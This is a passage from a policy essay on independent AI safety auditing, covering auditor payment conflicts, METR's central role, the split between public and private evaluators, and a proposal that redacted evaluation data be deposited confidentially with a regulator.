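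The record is worst for private auditors paid by the company they audit. Under New York's hiring law, some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it, and Boeing's managers could retaliate against employees who approved designs for the FAA. METR avoids much of this by taking no payment, but donations could not fund a whole industry of auditors. If a public body funded auditors through a levy on developers and assigned them itself, developers would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors.

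Accreditation would also have to account for how few such organisations exist. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of Britain's AISI, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR overlooked a type of fault, the company, AISI and the AI Office could all overlook it too. The ECB dealt with a similar risk by having specialists from other countries check each draft report.

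Stein and co-authors recommend that public bodies take part directly in the safety-critical evaluations that need access to a model's internals, where the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. This division fits most of the record, but access in 2026 did not follow it. A private group saw Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, and midway through that period the company turned away a government institute that wanted only to test a model before release.

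One inexpensive remedy for Anthropic's redactions would be to leave a sealed, complete copy with a public body that has a legal duty of secrecy, as bank supervisors have when they hold the files of competing banks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up, Brinsa reports. That is a serious objection to publishing the details, particularly when the danger under study is acceleration, but a much weaker one to sharing them confidentially with a regulator. The regulator could then have a second team reread the evidence, as the New York Comptroller did with the 32 companies' audits. Developers might respond by showing voluntary evaluators less, so a rule requiring the sealed copy would also have to give the regulator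 power to demand the data.
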